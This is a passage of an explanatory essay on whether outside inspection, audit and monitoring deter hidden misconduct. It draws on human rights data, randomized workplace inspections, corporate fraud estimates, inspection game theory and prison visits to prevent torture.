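# Whether outside inspection and audit deter hidden misconduct by organisations and states

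## What does it mean for inspection to deter misconduct, and how can anyone measure it?

In an outside inspection, people who do not belong to an organisation examine how it behaves. Safety officers walk through factories, accountants test company books, delegations talk to prisoners in their cells, and international teams take samples at nuclear plants. Some companies that train advanced AI models now admit outside assessors too. Inspectors look for wrongdoing, but governments and campaigners usually hope they will also deter it, so that a prison guard or finance director who knows an inspector may come does not commit the abuse in the first place. Deterrence is hard to establish because people hide this kind of misconduct.

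### Inspection, audit and monitoring

An inspection is an outsider's examination of a site, its people and its records, usually backed by a right of entry. For example, an officer from California's workplace safety regulator might visit a workshop to check the guards on the machines and read the injury log. An audit is an outsider's check of an organisation's claims or accounts against evidence and a stated standard. An accounting firm auditing a listed company tests whether the annual accounts follow the accounting rules, and can do much of that work without visiting a factory. Monitoring means watching conduct over time, with or without a right of entry. Amnesty International's researchers in London monitor governments by compiling annual country reports from the material of local human rights groups and, where a government permits it, from their own missions.

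In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Researchers on torture often call prison visits "monitoring", and a safety inspector may audit a firm's injury records during an inspection. The differences still matter for hidden misconduct, because an auditor who sees only ledgers can catch contradictions within them or with a bank statement, but can't check them against what is in the building, as an inspector on site can.

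### Deterrence, detection and correction

Suppose a factory owner wants to run a saw without its guard because the work goes faster. If an inspector notices the missing guard, that is detection. If the owner then fits one, that is correction. Deterrence happens when the owner fits the guard before anyone visits, expecting otherwise to be caught and suffer the consequences. Deterrence leaves no violation to record, so an inspectorate that reports its success as violations found and fixed doesn't count it. If an inspectorate finds no violations, it may have deterred everyone, or its officers may not have looked carefully enough.

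The same visit can also produce both correction and deterrence. Mendeloff and Gray (2005), writing on workplace safety, contrast a firm that repairs only the violation the inspector cited with one that improves its compliance across the board. The first response should reduce only injuries tied to the cited hazard, while the second should reduce other injuries as well. A firm may respond broadly because the visit raises its estimate of the chance of another inspection. The effect on the penalties it expects is harder to predict, because it probably depends on how the penalty it received compares with the one it expected. After a light fine, an owner could conclude that violations cost little. A firm may also respond broadly without fearing punishment. Mendeloff and Gray note that it may simply have slipped from its own policy of obeying the law and want to return to it.

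The effects described so far are on the inspected party, which criminologists call specific deterrence. Inspection may also deter others who have only heard about inspections, which they call general deterrence. In the late 1980s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, fined a few large manufacturing plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reports of injuries at similar plants then more than doubled, according to the Daily Herald. If the fines caused the increase, they deterred managers at plants that had not been fined from leaving injuries out of their logs, but the resulting statistics would have made work look twice as dangerous.

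### Why recorded abuse can rise while actual abuse falls

The trouble is a matter of multiplication:

recorded abuse = actual abuse × the share of abuse that gets recorded

Imagine a prison system with 100 beatings a year, of which 10% are recorded, giving 10 recorded cases. Inspectors begin visiting, guards grow more careful, and beatings fall to 60. But prisoners now have somebody to tell, so the recorded share rises to 40%, giving 24 recorded cases. Recorded beatings have more than doubled, although actual beatings have fallen by 40%. Inspection affects both the number of beatings and the share that is recorded, so one cannot tell from the recorded total alone which has changed.

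Human rights researchers have met this problem on a large scale. Clark and Sikkink (2010), in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, a draft of an article published in 2013, use "information effects" to mean changes in measures of abuse that result from changes in the amount and precision of information about a country. They examined two indices on which much of the statistical literature relies. The Political Terror Scale runs from 1 (the rule of law prevails) to 5 (terror reaches the whole population). The Cingranelli-Richards index (CIRI) adds up scores for torture, political killing, disappearance and political imprisonment, and runs from 0 (worst) to 8 (best). Coders produce both indices from the annual country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department.

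Those sources changed a great deal as more people looked for abuse, and for more kinds of it. Amnesty's staff grew from 40 in 1976 to 150 in 1981. The State Department had one official for human rights in the early 1970s and more than 100 staff in its human rights bureau by the end of the Clinton administration. In Latin America, the number of domestic human rights organisations rose from 220 to 550 between 1981 and 1990.

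The clearest case is Brazil, which a military regime ruled from 1964 to 1985. A later official commission listed the proven political killings and disappearances and found that they peaked between 1971 and 1974, became rare after 1979, and stopped after the transition to civilian rule. Yet Brazil's average on the Political Terror Scale went from 3 in the 1970s and 1980s to about 4, which is worse, in the democratic 1990s and 2000s. Its CIRI score also worsened, from 4.4 in the last years of military rule to 3.3. In 1976 Amnesty reported some 800 political prisoners, 23 disappeared people and systematic torture, and coders gave that report a 3. The government had refused Amnesty permission to visit. By 1987 Amnesty was sending missions and documenting police violence against criminal suspects and the failure of local authorities to investigate killings by landowners' gunmen. Clark and Sikkink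 think it quite possible that the police had been just as violent under the generals, but they cannot prove it because nobody was recording the violence then.

Guatemala's scores erred in the opposite direction, understating the abuse. The army's campaign against the Mayan population was at its height between 1980 and 1983. Yet CIRI gave the country only an intermediate score for torture in 1982, the worst year, and an intermediate score for political imprisonment in 1983. Clark and Sikkink suggest that a government that kills its presumed opponents holds few prisoners to count. Repression had also closed two of the most prominent local human rights groups, and the State Department, under an administration that wanted better relations with the Guatemalan government, played down the killing. Severe abuse can therefore leave a mild record because it removes the people who would report it.

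Clark and Sikkink also tested the effect statistically. They regressed each country's score on the length of the report it was coded from, the country's score the year before, and the score coded from the other organisation's report, a rough control for actual abuse. An extra 100 words in an Amnesty entry was associated with a change of slightly under one hundredth of the full scale, which they interpreted as a worse score. The histories of Brazil and Guatemala are stronger evidence than this regression. The control is weak because both organisations drew on the same growing network of informants, and the draft describes the rescaled index inconsistently, first with 1 as the best score and later with higher scores as worse.

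The same effect distorts states' own statistics. Carver points out in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* that torturers work in secret and states rarely keep count. A state tends to start documenting torture around the time it commits to ending it. Honest governments can therefore look worse than brutal ones, and a researcher who takes the figures at face value may conclude that reform caused torture.

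### Research designs that get round the problem

Regulators send inspectors where somebody has died or complained, so inspected workplaces are already more dangerous than others, and comparing the two groups makes inspection look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection can make inspection look more effective than it is, because a plant that has just had an exceptionally bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not it is inspected.

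Random assignment removes both distortions. If a lottery decides who gets a visit, the inspected and uninspected groups differ at the outset only by chance. California's safety regulator selects some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compares 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

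Choosing whom to inspect by lottery does not fix a bad measure of misconduct, though. If the California researchers had counted injuries in employers' own logs, an inspection might have changed the record-keeping as well as the danger. They used workers' compensation claims instead. An employer can pressure an injured worker not to claim, but claims are harder to falsify because the worker wants the money and the insurer keeps its own records. Physical measurements are even harder to fake. An engineer who suspects a road contractor of billing for gravel that never arrived can cut a core out of the finished road and compare its depth with the invoices, a test the contractor can pass only by laying the gravel.

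Sometimes the inspector's own report is doubtful, because the inspector may be lazy, bribed or anxious to keep a client. Researchers test such reports with a back-check, in which a second, independent team measures the same thing again at a random sample of the sites. The second team visits soon after the first, and the first team isn't told which sites will be rechecked. One mismatch proves little, since a chimney's emissions can vary from day to day. If the first readings are cleaner than the second at site after site, the first team has been biasing its reports. The method fails if the same party pays both teams.

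Even a well-designed experiment that inspects firms at random can miss general deterrence, which is the effect of the threat of inspection on firms that aren't visited. If the threat makes those firms behave better, they come to resemble the visited firms, and the measured effect of inspection shrinks, possibly to zero. To capture general deterrence, a researcher has to randomise the threat itself, for example by telling some districts that every site will be inspected, leaving other districts at the usual odds, and comparing whole districts.

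When researchers can't run an experiment, they look for evidence that the suspected party did not control. Clark and Sikkink compared the two indices with the findings of truth commissions, which had compiled lists of named victims after the violence, although these omit anyone whom nobody named. Carver and his colleague Lisa Handley built their own torture score from documents and interviews. Researchers can also wait for an accident that suddenly exposes one group of organisations to far more scrutiny than the rest.

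### How much corporate fraud stays hidden

Such an accident happened to the clients of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen audited Enron, the energy company that fell into scandal in the autumn of 2001, and collapsed soon afterwards. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen, and they all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear inheriting another Enron. Journalists, short-sellers and the companies' own directors also examined the books. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this extra scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected.

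What anyone can observe is the share of firms that commit fraud and get caught. The share that commit fraud at all follows from a rule of conditional probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught, given fraud)

To estimate the last term, which is unknown, Dyck and colleagues assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal, and that the scrutiny afterwards exposed every fraud among them. If both assumptions hold, the rate of exposed fraud among former Andersen clients equals the true rate at all companies. Dividing the rate of exposed fraud at other companies by this true rate gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light. For example, if fraud is exposed at 3 in 100 former Andersen clients and 1 in 100 other companies, one fraud in three normally comes to light. This share counts fraud exposed by any route, so it is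 not the chance that a single audit will find a given fraud.

The count includes only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. No one had foreseen Andersen's fall, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred frauds already under way, and the comparison measures only detection. The sample consisted of 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million.

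| Measure of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by auditors | 21 | 0.29 |
| Accounts restated for more than clerical error | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud class actions | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues consider the auditor-exposed frauds and the restatements the most reliable measures, since a new auditor is well placed to find both. Pooling them gives a detected share of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came out in a class action. Dividing that by 0.33 gives their main estimate that roughly 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any year, with an interval from 7% to 14%. The same calculation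 for restatements implies that 41% of companies misreport their accounts, often in ways far short of fraud.

The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is surely false, but if new auditors missed some, the true detected share is below 0.33 and more fraud stays hidden. The assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than average is riskier, because if they were worse, the method overstates hidden fraud everywhere. Dyck and colleagues tested this at length. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients looked no more fraudulent than other firms. Other researchers had found more aggressive accounting among clients of Andersen's Houston office, but leaving out Texan companies barely changes the estimates. In 2004–2006, after the panic had passed, former Andersen clients and other companies no longer differed significantly in how often misconduct surfaced. It is harder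 to rule out that nervous new auditors may have insisted on restating judgement calls that calmer ones would have let pass, which would also make normal detection look worse than it is.

The numbers are also small. The published totals and ratio imply that 7 of the 21 frauds exposed by auditors were at former Andersen clients. When Dyck and colleagues drop communications and transport companies, the detected share on that measure rises from 0.29 to 0.59, while the restatement figure, based on 168 cases, hardly changes. The class actions in the data ended in settlements, so no court established intent, and the 10% is strictly a rate of alleged fraud.

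The estimate that 10% of companies commit fraud also depends on the choice of detection rate. Dyck and colleagues divide the class-action count by the detection rate for auditor-exposed frauds and restatements. Dividing by the class actions' own rate of 0.47 lowers the estimate to about 7%. They avoid the 0.47 rate because auditors are unlikely to uncover something like price-fixing however hard they look, so it is probably too high. An earlier draft (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2014) put the detected share at one quarter and the share of large companies engaged in fraud at one in seven. It is safer to say that somewhere between a quarter and a half of frauds come to light than to say that one third do, and this range describes companies whose accounts outside auditors were already checking every year.

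## Under what conditions does theory say inspection will deter?

Economic theories of deterrence start with somebody working out whether it pays to break a rule. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumes that people offend when they expect more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Let g be the gain from misconduct that nobody detects, and let F be what an offender loses on detection, on top of giving up g. If the chance of detection and punishment is P, misconduct does not pay when

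P × (g + F) > g

The left-hand side is the expected penalty, including the forfeited gain. The condition is equivalent to P > g/(g + F). A firm that would gain 10 by breaking a rule, but lose that gain and another 90 if caught, should obey once the chance of detection exceeds 10%.

Evidence from Arthur Andersen's former clients suggested that between a quarter and a half of corporate frauds come to light. At those odds, exposure would have to cost roughly one to three times the gain to deter a fraudster who cares only about expected money.

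Becker also looked for the cheapest way to deter offences. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only transfers it from the offender to the government. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the chance of punishment, double the punishment and save money without causing any more offences. It could keep doing this until it caught almost nobody and imposed ruinous punishments on those it did catch. In Becker's framework, certainty of punishment deters more than severity, as judges tended to think, only if offenders like taking risks. If they dislike risk, severity deters more.

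Becker treats the chance of detection as something the government sets. But inspectors choose where to go partly by how much misconduct they expect, and the firms they visit can make misconduct harder to find.

### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied inspection since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on how to verify disarmament (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), also covers auditing and environmental surveillance. In the simplest game, an inspector decides whether to visit a firm and the firm decides whether to violate the rules, neither knowing the other's choice.

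A visit costs the inspector c, and the inspector loses L from a violation that nobody stops. A visit to a violating firm catches and stops the violation with probability d, the detection probability. The table shows each side's expected payoffs.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, firm 0 | Inspector −L, firm g |
| Inspector visits | Inspector −c, firm 0 | Inspector −c − (1 − d)L, firm g − d(g + F) |

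Suppose the inspector visits with probability p. The firm then expects g − pd(g + F) from violating and nothing from complying. If violating pays, the firm will do it, and the inspector will want to visit more often. If it doesn't pay, the firm will comply, and the inspector will want to save the cost of visiting. The two sides settle only where the firm has no reason to prefer either choice:

p = g / (d(g + F))

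The inspector's side works in the same way. If the firm violates with probability q, a visit saves the inspector qdL on average and costs c. The inspector has no preference between visiting and staying away when these are equal:

q = c / (dL)

The two probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, which means neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Across many similar firms, one can read p as the share inspected and q as the share violating.

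This solution exists only if a visit to a firm known to be violating is worth its cost (c is less than dL) and d is greater than g/(g + F). When d is below that threshold, the formula gives an inspection rate above 100%. Even a firm certain to be inspected will then violate, because the inspectors are too likely to miss the violation or do nothing about it. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state deciding whether to cheat on an arms control treaty.

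### Why a higher penalty may not reduce violations

The penalty F appears in the formula for inspections but not in the formula for violations. If a legislature doubles the fine, firms will at first have good reason to comply. Inspectors will then find fewer violations and cut back their visits until violating is just worth the risk again. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, applied this reasoning to police and criminals and concluded that higher penalties do not affect crime. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, reports that higher penalties still change what the police do but do not change the level of crime in two more elaborate models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more strategies.

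In this model, the violation rate falls if visits are cheaper, detection is more likely, or L is larger. L is the loss to the inspector, which may be much smaller than the harm to the victims. An inspectorate that nobody blames for the abuse it misses has little reason to inspect, so firms can violate more often before it does.

Tsebelis's result depends on details of the model that other researchers have changed. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the model using research on criminal justice, mostly from the United Kingdom, and finds that harsher punishment may affect offending after all, though less reliably than rewards for obeying the law.

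It also matters who keeps the fine. Avenhaus models ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where the operator keeps what its inspectors collect. In equilibrium, the share of passengers who dodge the fare equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine. A higher fine therefore does reduce fare-dodging, because it makes checks worth more to the operator. In the model, the fines also exactly cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that habitual fare-dodgers recognise the inspectors and get away before the check.

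The most important change is to let the inspector make a binding promise. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) builds on an observation that Michael Maschler made in the 1960s. Suppose the inspector announces the inspection rate p from the formula above and leaves each decision to a lottery that the firm can verify. The inspection rate is the same as before, but the inspector can no longer cut back when firms behave, so the firm gains nothing by violating and in equilibrium always complies. At exactly p the firm is indifferent, but a slightly higher rate makes it prefer to comply. A higher penalty is now useful because it lets the inspector promise fewer visits. Tsebelis's argument therefore applies much less to inspectors who have committed to a lottery than to those who are free to inspect less when firms seem to be complying.

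### A worked example

The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real inspectorate. A firm gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 90 if caught. A visit costs the inspector 1 and an unstopped violation costs 20. For a visit to succeed, four things have to go right:

- the inspectors get access to the relevant place and people (probability 0.8);
- the records they need are intact (0.9);
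- they recognise the violation when they see it (0.7);
- somebody acts on the finding (0.8).

Multiplying these gives a detection probability d of about 0.40, although no single step looks especially weak. This is above the threshold g/(g + F), which is 0.10, so inspection can deter. In equilibrium the inspector visits about 25% of firms and about 12% of firms violate. Violations and visits together cost the inspector about 2.5 per firm. If the inspector instead commits to visiting 25% of firms by lottery, violations stop and the cost falls to about 0.25 per firm, all of it from visits.

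If violating firms destroy or alter their records, so that the records are intact at only one visit in five, the detection probability falls to about 0.09, just below the threshold. A violating firm that is certain to be inspected still expects a net gain of about 1, so every firm will violate. The inspector will visit every firm anyway, because even a 9% chance of stopping a violation is worth more than the visit costs. The number of visits will therefore be exceptionally high, even though they deter no one.

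Better access would help little. Even if inspectors could go everywhere and speak to everyone, d would rise only to 0.11, and they would have to visit about nine firms in ten to deter misconduct. To deter it while inspecting 25% of firms, as before, the legislature would have to raise F from 90 to 440.

The alternative is to punish missing records. Suppose a firm pays 40 whenever inspectors notice a gap, and they notice 60% of gaps. A violator whose records are missing at four visits in five then expects to pay an extra 19 per inspection. Honest firms, whose records are missing at one visit in ten on the original figures, expect to pay 2.4. Firms that expect a visit again do better by complying than by violating, and inspecting 39% of firms is enough to deter violations.

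| Situation | Detection probability | Inspection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Violators leave the records alone | 0.40 | 25% |
| Violators destroy most records | 0.09 | No rate is enough |
| The same, with a penalty of 40 for missing records | 0.09 | 39% |

The last row assumes that the inspector is committed to the inspection rate. If the inspector is free to choose, the choice depends on what happens after a gap in the records is noticed. If the gap leads only to a fine that goes to the treasury, visits still stop just 9% of violations, and the equilibrium violation rate is 56%. If the gap also gives the inspector grounds to stop the violation, the violation rate falls to about 9%, lower than before anyone altered the records.

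The penalty also has to rise from 40 to about 75 to preserve the records. Below that, a firm that is going to violate still does better by destroying them.

### The economics of concealment

In the example, destroying records cost the firm nothing. Real offenders spend money and effort on concealment, and several economists have included this in the theory. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that such spending undermines the case for rare but very large fines. The larger the fine, the more an offender will spend to escape it, and society gets nothing for that money, so the best fine may be below the maximum. Heyes (1994) describes firms that reduce their "inspectability" to environmental inspectors, though he calls the evidence anecdotal.

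Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, states the general principle that punishing a violation discourages it but also encourages those who still commit it to hide it better. In the worked example, a violator who faces a visit and a penalty of 90 should be willing to pay up to 31 to make the records disappear. Raising the penalty to 440 to make up for the lost records increases that figure to 141.

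Sanchirico also doubts the remedy in the last row of the table. In the years before he wrote, prosecutors had brought several well-known cases over cover-ups. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 of destroying documents from its Enron audits, though the Supreme Court later reversed the conviction because the jury instructions were too broad. In January 2003 the US Sentencing Commission in effect doubled the sentence for the most serious obstruction. He argues that such penalties lead offenders to cover up less, but also to take more trouble to hide the covering up they still do. In the example, suppose violators respond to the penalty for gaps by forging convincing replacements, so that inspectors notice 10% of them instead of 60%. A violator certain of a visit now expects to lose 2.2, while an honest firm with ordinary gaps expects to lose 2.4. Cheating is again the better choice, before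 counting the cost of the forgeries.

Penalties for missing records still work, but only as long as gaps stay easy to notice. Sanchirico would rather design investigations to make concealment difficult in the first place, by exploiting the limits of people's memory and reasoning and the mistrust among those who must keep a secret together. Interviewing three colleagues separately about the same afternoon exploits both. The later section on record-keeping examines the evidence on whether firms and governments falsify their records on this scale.

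Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled price-fixing cartels and found that a higher fine can lead a cartel to spend more on concealment and then, feeling safer, to overcharge its customers by more. In the model, this happens only where the authorities also run a leniency programme, which offers lighter treatment to members who confess. Mungan (2018), in *Avoidance, Errors and the Optimal Standard of Proof*, concludes that when offenders can hide evidence, the best standard of proof is lower than "more likely than not". A lower standard would catch more people who hide evidence, but it would also punish more innocent people, such as the honest firms with gaps in their files, and so weaken the incentive to obey the law.

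### Random and predictable checks

Whether inspectors should keep their plans secret depends on how many visits they can make and how large the penalty is. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, uses the example of police on a road. If there are plenty of police, or the fine is large compared with the benefit of speeding, the police should hide, and drivers will keep to the limit everywhere. If there are few police and fines are low, hidden police deter nobody, because the risk at any one point is too small to matter. They do better to announce where they are, so that drivers at least slow down there.

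The same is true of the firms in the example when their records are left alone. Deterring them then requires an inspection rate of about 25%. An inspectorate that can visit 30% of firms should choose them at random, which will make every firm comply. If it can visit only 20%, random visits across the industry will deter no one, but it can make at least that 20% comply by naming them in advance.

It can do better still by combining the two. Suppose it draws 80% of firms by lottery, tells them they are in this year's pool, and visits a quarter of the pool without warning. That uses the same number of visits, and every firm in the pool now faces a high enough risk of a visit to make it comply. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) uses this kind of reasoning to explain why police forces crack down intermittently, and finds support for it in Belgian traffic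 data.

Announcing a visit is less useful when the misconduct is easy to interrupt. A factory that unlocks its fire exits for an announced visit may lock them again that afternoon. By contrast, a driver who slows down for a known speed trap is doing what the police wanted on that stretch of road. The later section on the timing of misconduct looks at how often organisations stop misconduct only for the visit.

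Even unannounced visits become predictable if the inspected party knows how many are left. Von Stengel analyses an inspector who has a fixed number of visits to use over a longer period and detects a violation only by being there when it happens. Suppose the inspector has one visit for the year, the visit always detects a violation in progress, and the penalty is nine times the gain from a violation. If the visit is still unused with n months left, counting the current one, his formula implies that the inspector should come that month with probability 1/(n + 9). That is 1 in 21 in January and 1 in 11 in November, and there is a 48% chance that the visit is still unused when December begins. The inspector holds back because a firm that has had its visit can commit violations undetected for the rest of the year. Even so, a firm planning a single violation can expect to keep about half the gain.

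Von Stengel shows that if the inspector is bound to this schedule, the firm complies as long as visits remain and violates as soon as they run out. An inspectorate with a small budget therefore has a reason to keep a second visit possible, even if it rarely makes one.

### What the models leave out

These models treat the firm as a single decision-maker that receives all the gains and pays all the penalties. In a real company, a plant manager who puts off a safety repair may collect a bonus this year, while the shareholders pay the fine three years later. The manager gets g and others bear most of F, so a penalty that looks large enough to deter the company may hardly affect the person making the decision. Divided interests can also help the inspector, because a cover-up needs people who gain nothing from it to stay silent.

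The simple game only partly represents reputation. F can include lost customers, but the game is played once, while real firms and inspectors meet repeatedly. A firm may obey so that it is inspected less often in future, and an inspectorate may pursue a small case at a loss so that other firms believe its threats.

The calculations also assume that the firm knows p and d, which even the inspector may not know. People who have never had an inspection have to guess. Many people do not calculate, and follow the rules from habit or because they think it is right. Becker allows for a person's willingness to break the law, but combines it with income and other influences in one catch-all variable. If most firms are like the one Mendeloff and Gray imagined, which had slipped from its own policy of obeying the law and wanted to return to it, inspection may improve behaviour at detection rates far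 below the threshold.

Lastly, the game assumes that the inspector is honest. A firm caught in the example would lose its gain of 10 and a further 90, so it would pay an inspector up to 100 not to report it. If inspectors accept 30, the inspection rate needed to deter rises from 25% to 83%, and if they accept less than about 25, no rate is enough. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, conclude that bribery weakens deterrence and deserves the maximum penalty. The effect of the penalty may depend on who is punished. In a version of the inspection game with corrupt officials, Spengler (2012) finds that punishing the person who offers the bribe more heavily leads to fewer offers but more completed deals, because officials become more willing to do what they were bribed to do. Punishing the official more heavily has the opposite effect.

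## Do visits to prisons and police stations reduce torture?

Torture in custody is a difficult case for inspection because officials commit it behind locked doors, and the main witnesses are prisoners who remain in their power after the inspectors leave. The state that should punish the torturers also employs them. Governments and campaigners have still made visits to places of detention one of their main defences against torture. Most of the evidence on whether these visits work comes from one study.

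### How preventive visiting began

The idea came from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss-based organisation whose delegates visit prisoners of war and, where a government agrees, other detainees. They talk to prisoners without guards present and normally report only to the authorities. In the 1970s Jean-Jacques Gautier, a Geneva banker, proposed a treaty to open ordinary places of detention to similar visits. He wanted independent experts to visit prisons, police stations and psychiatric hospitals worldwide without warning, according to Open Society Foundations' *Four Countries That Opened Their Closed Institutions—and Prevented Torture*. In 1977 he founded the organisation now called the Association for the Prevention of Torture (APT), which still campaigns for such visits.

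European governments took up the idea first, in a 1987 convention that set up the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT). The committee's task is to examine "by means of visits" how states treat people deprived of their liberty (Article 1, quoted in the CPT's *13th General Report*). Its delegations may enter any place where a public authority holds people, and may interview them in private. The CPT's *29th General Report* calls private interviews a "ground-breaking new right" and counts tens of thousands of them. The committee keeps its findings confidential unless the government agrees to publish them, but it can speak out publicly about a government that refuses to cooperate. In exceptional circumstances, governments may object to a visit, for example because an urgent interrogation about a serious crime is under way.

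The United Nations followed in 2002 with the Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture (OPCAT), which came into force in 2006. It created a Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, whose 25 experts visit the states that have joined. Each of those states must also set up its own visiting body, called a national preventive mechanism, within a year. According to *(Semi)independent Human Rights Advocates* (Heintze, 2025), the state is supposed to let this body into every part of a place of detention, show it the records and, ideally, let it talk to detainees in private.

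None of these bodies can punish anyone, so their visits can deter only if someone else acts on their reports. Heintze describes a German case in which this happened. Germany's national mechanism had criticised random strip searches at Straubing prison. Peter Roth, who was serving a life sentence there, submitted the mechanism's report to the European Court of Human Rights, and in 2020 the court ordered Germany to pay him €12,000.

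### What Carver and Handley found

In 2011 APT commissioned the study that became Carver and Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* Carver and Handley note in their *Introduction* that international bodies had long urged states to adopt preventive measures based on common sense, but nobody had tested them systematically. More than 20 researchers gathered evidence on 16 countries, from Norway to Ethiopia, for every year from 1985 to 2014, a total of 480 country-years.

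The team scored 66 preventive measures from 0 to 2, where 2 meant that a country met international standards. The measures fell into four groups: detention procedures, prosecution of torturers, complaints bodies, and monitoring by outside visitors. The team scored law and practice separately, because police may keep lawyers out even where the law gives detainees a right to one.

The team scored torture itself from 0 to 5 in each country, with up to 3 points for frequency, another point if it occurred throughout the country, and another if the methods were especially severe. Existing indices were unsuitable, partly because of the information effects described earlier. On one of them, torture looked much more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia. The team started from human rights reports written at the time and checked them against other reports, statistics and interviews.

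The average torture score fell over the 30 years. Better practice was associated with less torture in all four groups, but much more strongly in some than in others.

| Group of measures | Correlation with the torture score | Share of variation it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Detention practice | −0.763 | 58% |
| Prosecution practice | −0.558 | 31% |
| Monitoring practice | −0.457 | 21% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. The shares overlap because countries that do well on one group of measures tend to do well on others. In Carver and Handley's multivariate model, which also controlled for democracy, conflict, national income and population, detention practice was the only group of preventive measures that remained statistically significant. Laws were only weakly related to torture, and complaints bodies had no detectable effect.

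The detention measure most closely associated with less torture was the absence of unofficial detention, meaning that police hold suspects only where the law allows it. Telling the family, letting the suspect see a lawyer and having a doctor examine the suspect also mattered. All of these put someone from outside the police in touch with the suspect, or at least aware of the arrest, during the hours when the police most want a confession. A lawyer can sit through the interrogation, but a visiting delegation is seldom there when it happens.

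The case histories make the statistical result more convincing. In *Detention safeguards*, Carver credits the near-disappearance of torture from British criminal justice to a 1984 law that gave suspects free lawyers in every police station and required electronic recording of interviews. (Recordings can go missing when a suspect alleges abuse, as the later section on record-keeping discusses.) Israel's criminal justice system protects suspects' rights effectively, while the occupied Palestinian territories lack these safeguards, and torture occurs there. Safeguards can't explain the whole difference, since a conflict also divides the two populations.

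Reducing the motive for torture also helped. In the inspection game, a confession is a large part of the gain from torture. Where police could build a case from phone data or surveillance, confessions were worth less to them and torture declined. Georgia and Kyrgyzstan lost many trained investigators when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and torture rose sharply because the new officers did not know how else to solve crimes.

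### Why visitors often missed the torture

By 2014, monitoring had improved more than any other group of measures and came closest to international standards. But visitors often went to prisons, where the danger was lower. Torture is most likely in the first hours and days after arrest, when the suspect is in a police station. By the time visitors met a prisoner, the interrogation might have been over for months. APT reported that Carver and Handley advised monitors to spend more time in police stations and other places that hold suspects just after arrest.

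Even monitors who go to police stations rarely go often enough. The United Kingdom's official inspectorates have aimed to visit police custody suites at least once every six years and prisons normally every five, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The role of inspection in preventing torture*. If a suspect spends three days in a cell, an inspection once in six years has about a 1 in 730 chance of falling within those days. Britain also has volunteer custody visitors, who go far more frequently. The CPT has no such help, and in 2025 it made a record 22 country visits and saw 69 police stations, according to The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions*.

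Georgia tried much more intensive monitoring in the mid-2000s. Monitors visited police stations in certain areas every week, and police torture there fell dramatically. At that rate, someone held for three days has a 3 in 7 chance of being there during a visit. Petersen (2018), in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture*, treats Georgia as evidence of what good monitoring can do. Petersen, a doctor and former vice-chair of the UN subcommittee, thinks the presence of monitors will normally deter torture only if they come very frequently. He also notes that Georgia was promoting an anti-torture law and educating the public and officials at the same time, so the visits can't explain all of the fall.

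Among the monitoring practices that Carver and Handley scored, the one most strongly associated with less torture was the authorities not punishing monitors for their work. Interviewing detainees came next, followed by training the monitors and publishing their reports. Petersen finds this order puzzling, since leaving monitors unpunished cannot in itself stop an officer from beating a suspect. He sees it as a precondition for useful visits. It may also indicate that a government has little to hide.

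Prisoners run a greater risk than monitors because they remain in custody after the visit. Carver and Handley identify fear of reprisals as a major obstacle and stress that prisoners need protection when they talk to visitors, but they did not measure reprisals systematically. Retaliation can be legal. In Hungary, prosecutors could charge people with slander for making an unfounded accusation of ill-treatment against a named officer, and a poor medical examination could make a true accusation look unfounded. In Ethiopia, guards or police listened to the interviews. Petersen warns that visitors may end up interviewing the dominant prisoners, who share in the bribes that staff collect and want to keep them secret.

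### Turkey's fall and rise

Turkey is the study's best-known success. The CPT had been visiting since 1990 and had publicly condemned torture by Turkish police in 1992 and 1996, but the torture continued. From 1999, successive governments wanted to join the European Union and introduced safeguards for detainees. Carver reports a dramatic improvement, with police first moving to less severe methods and then torturing less often.

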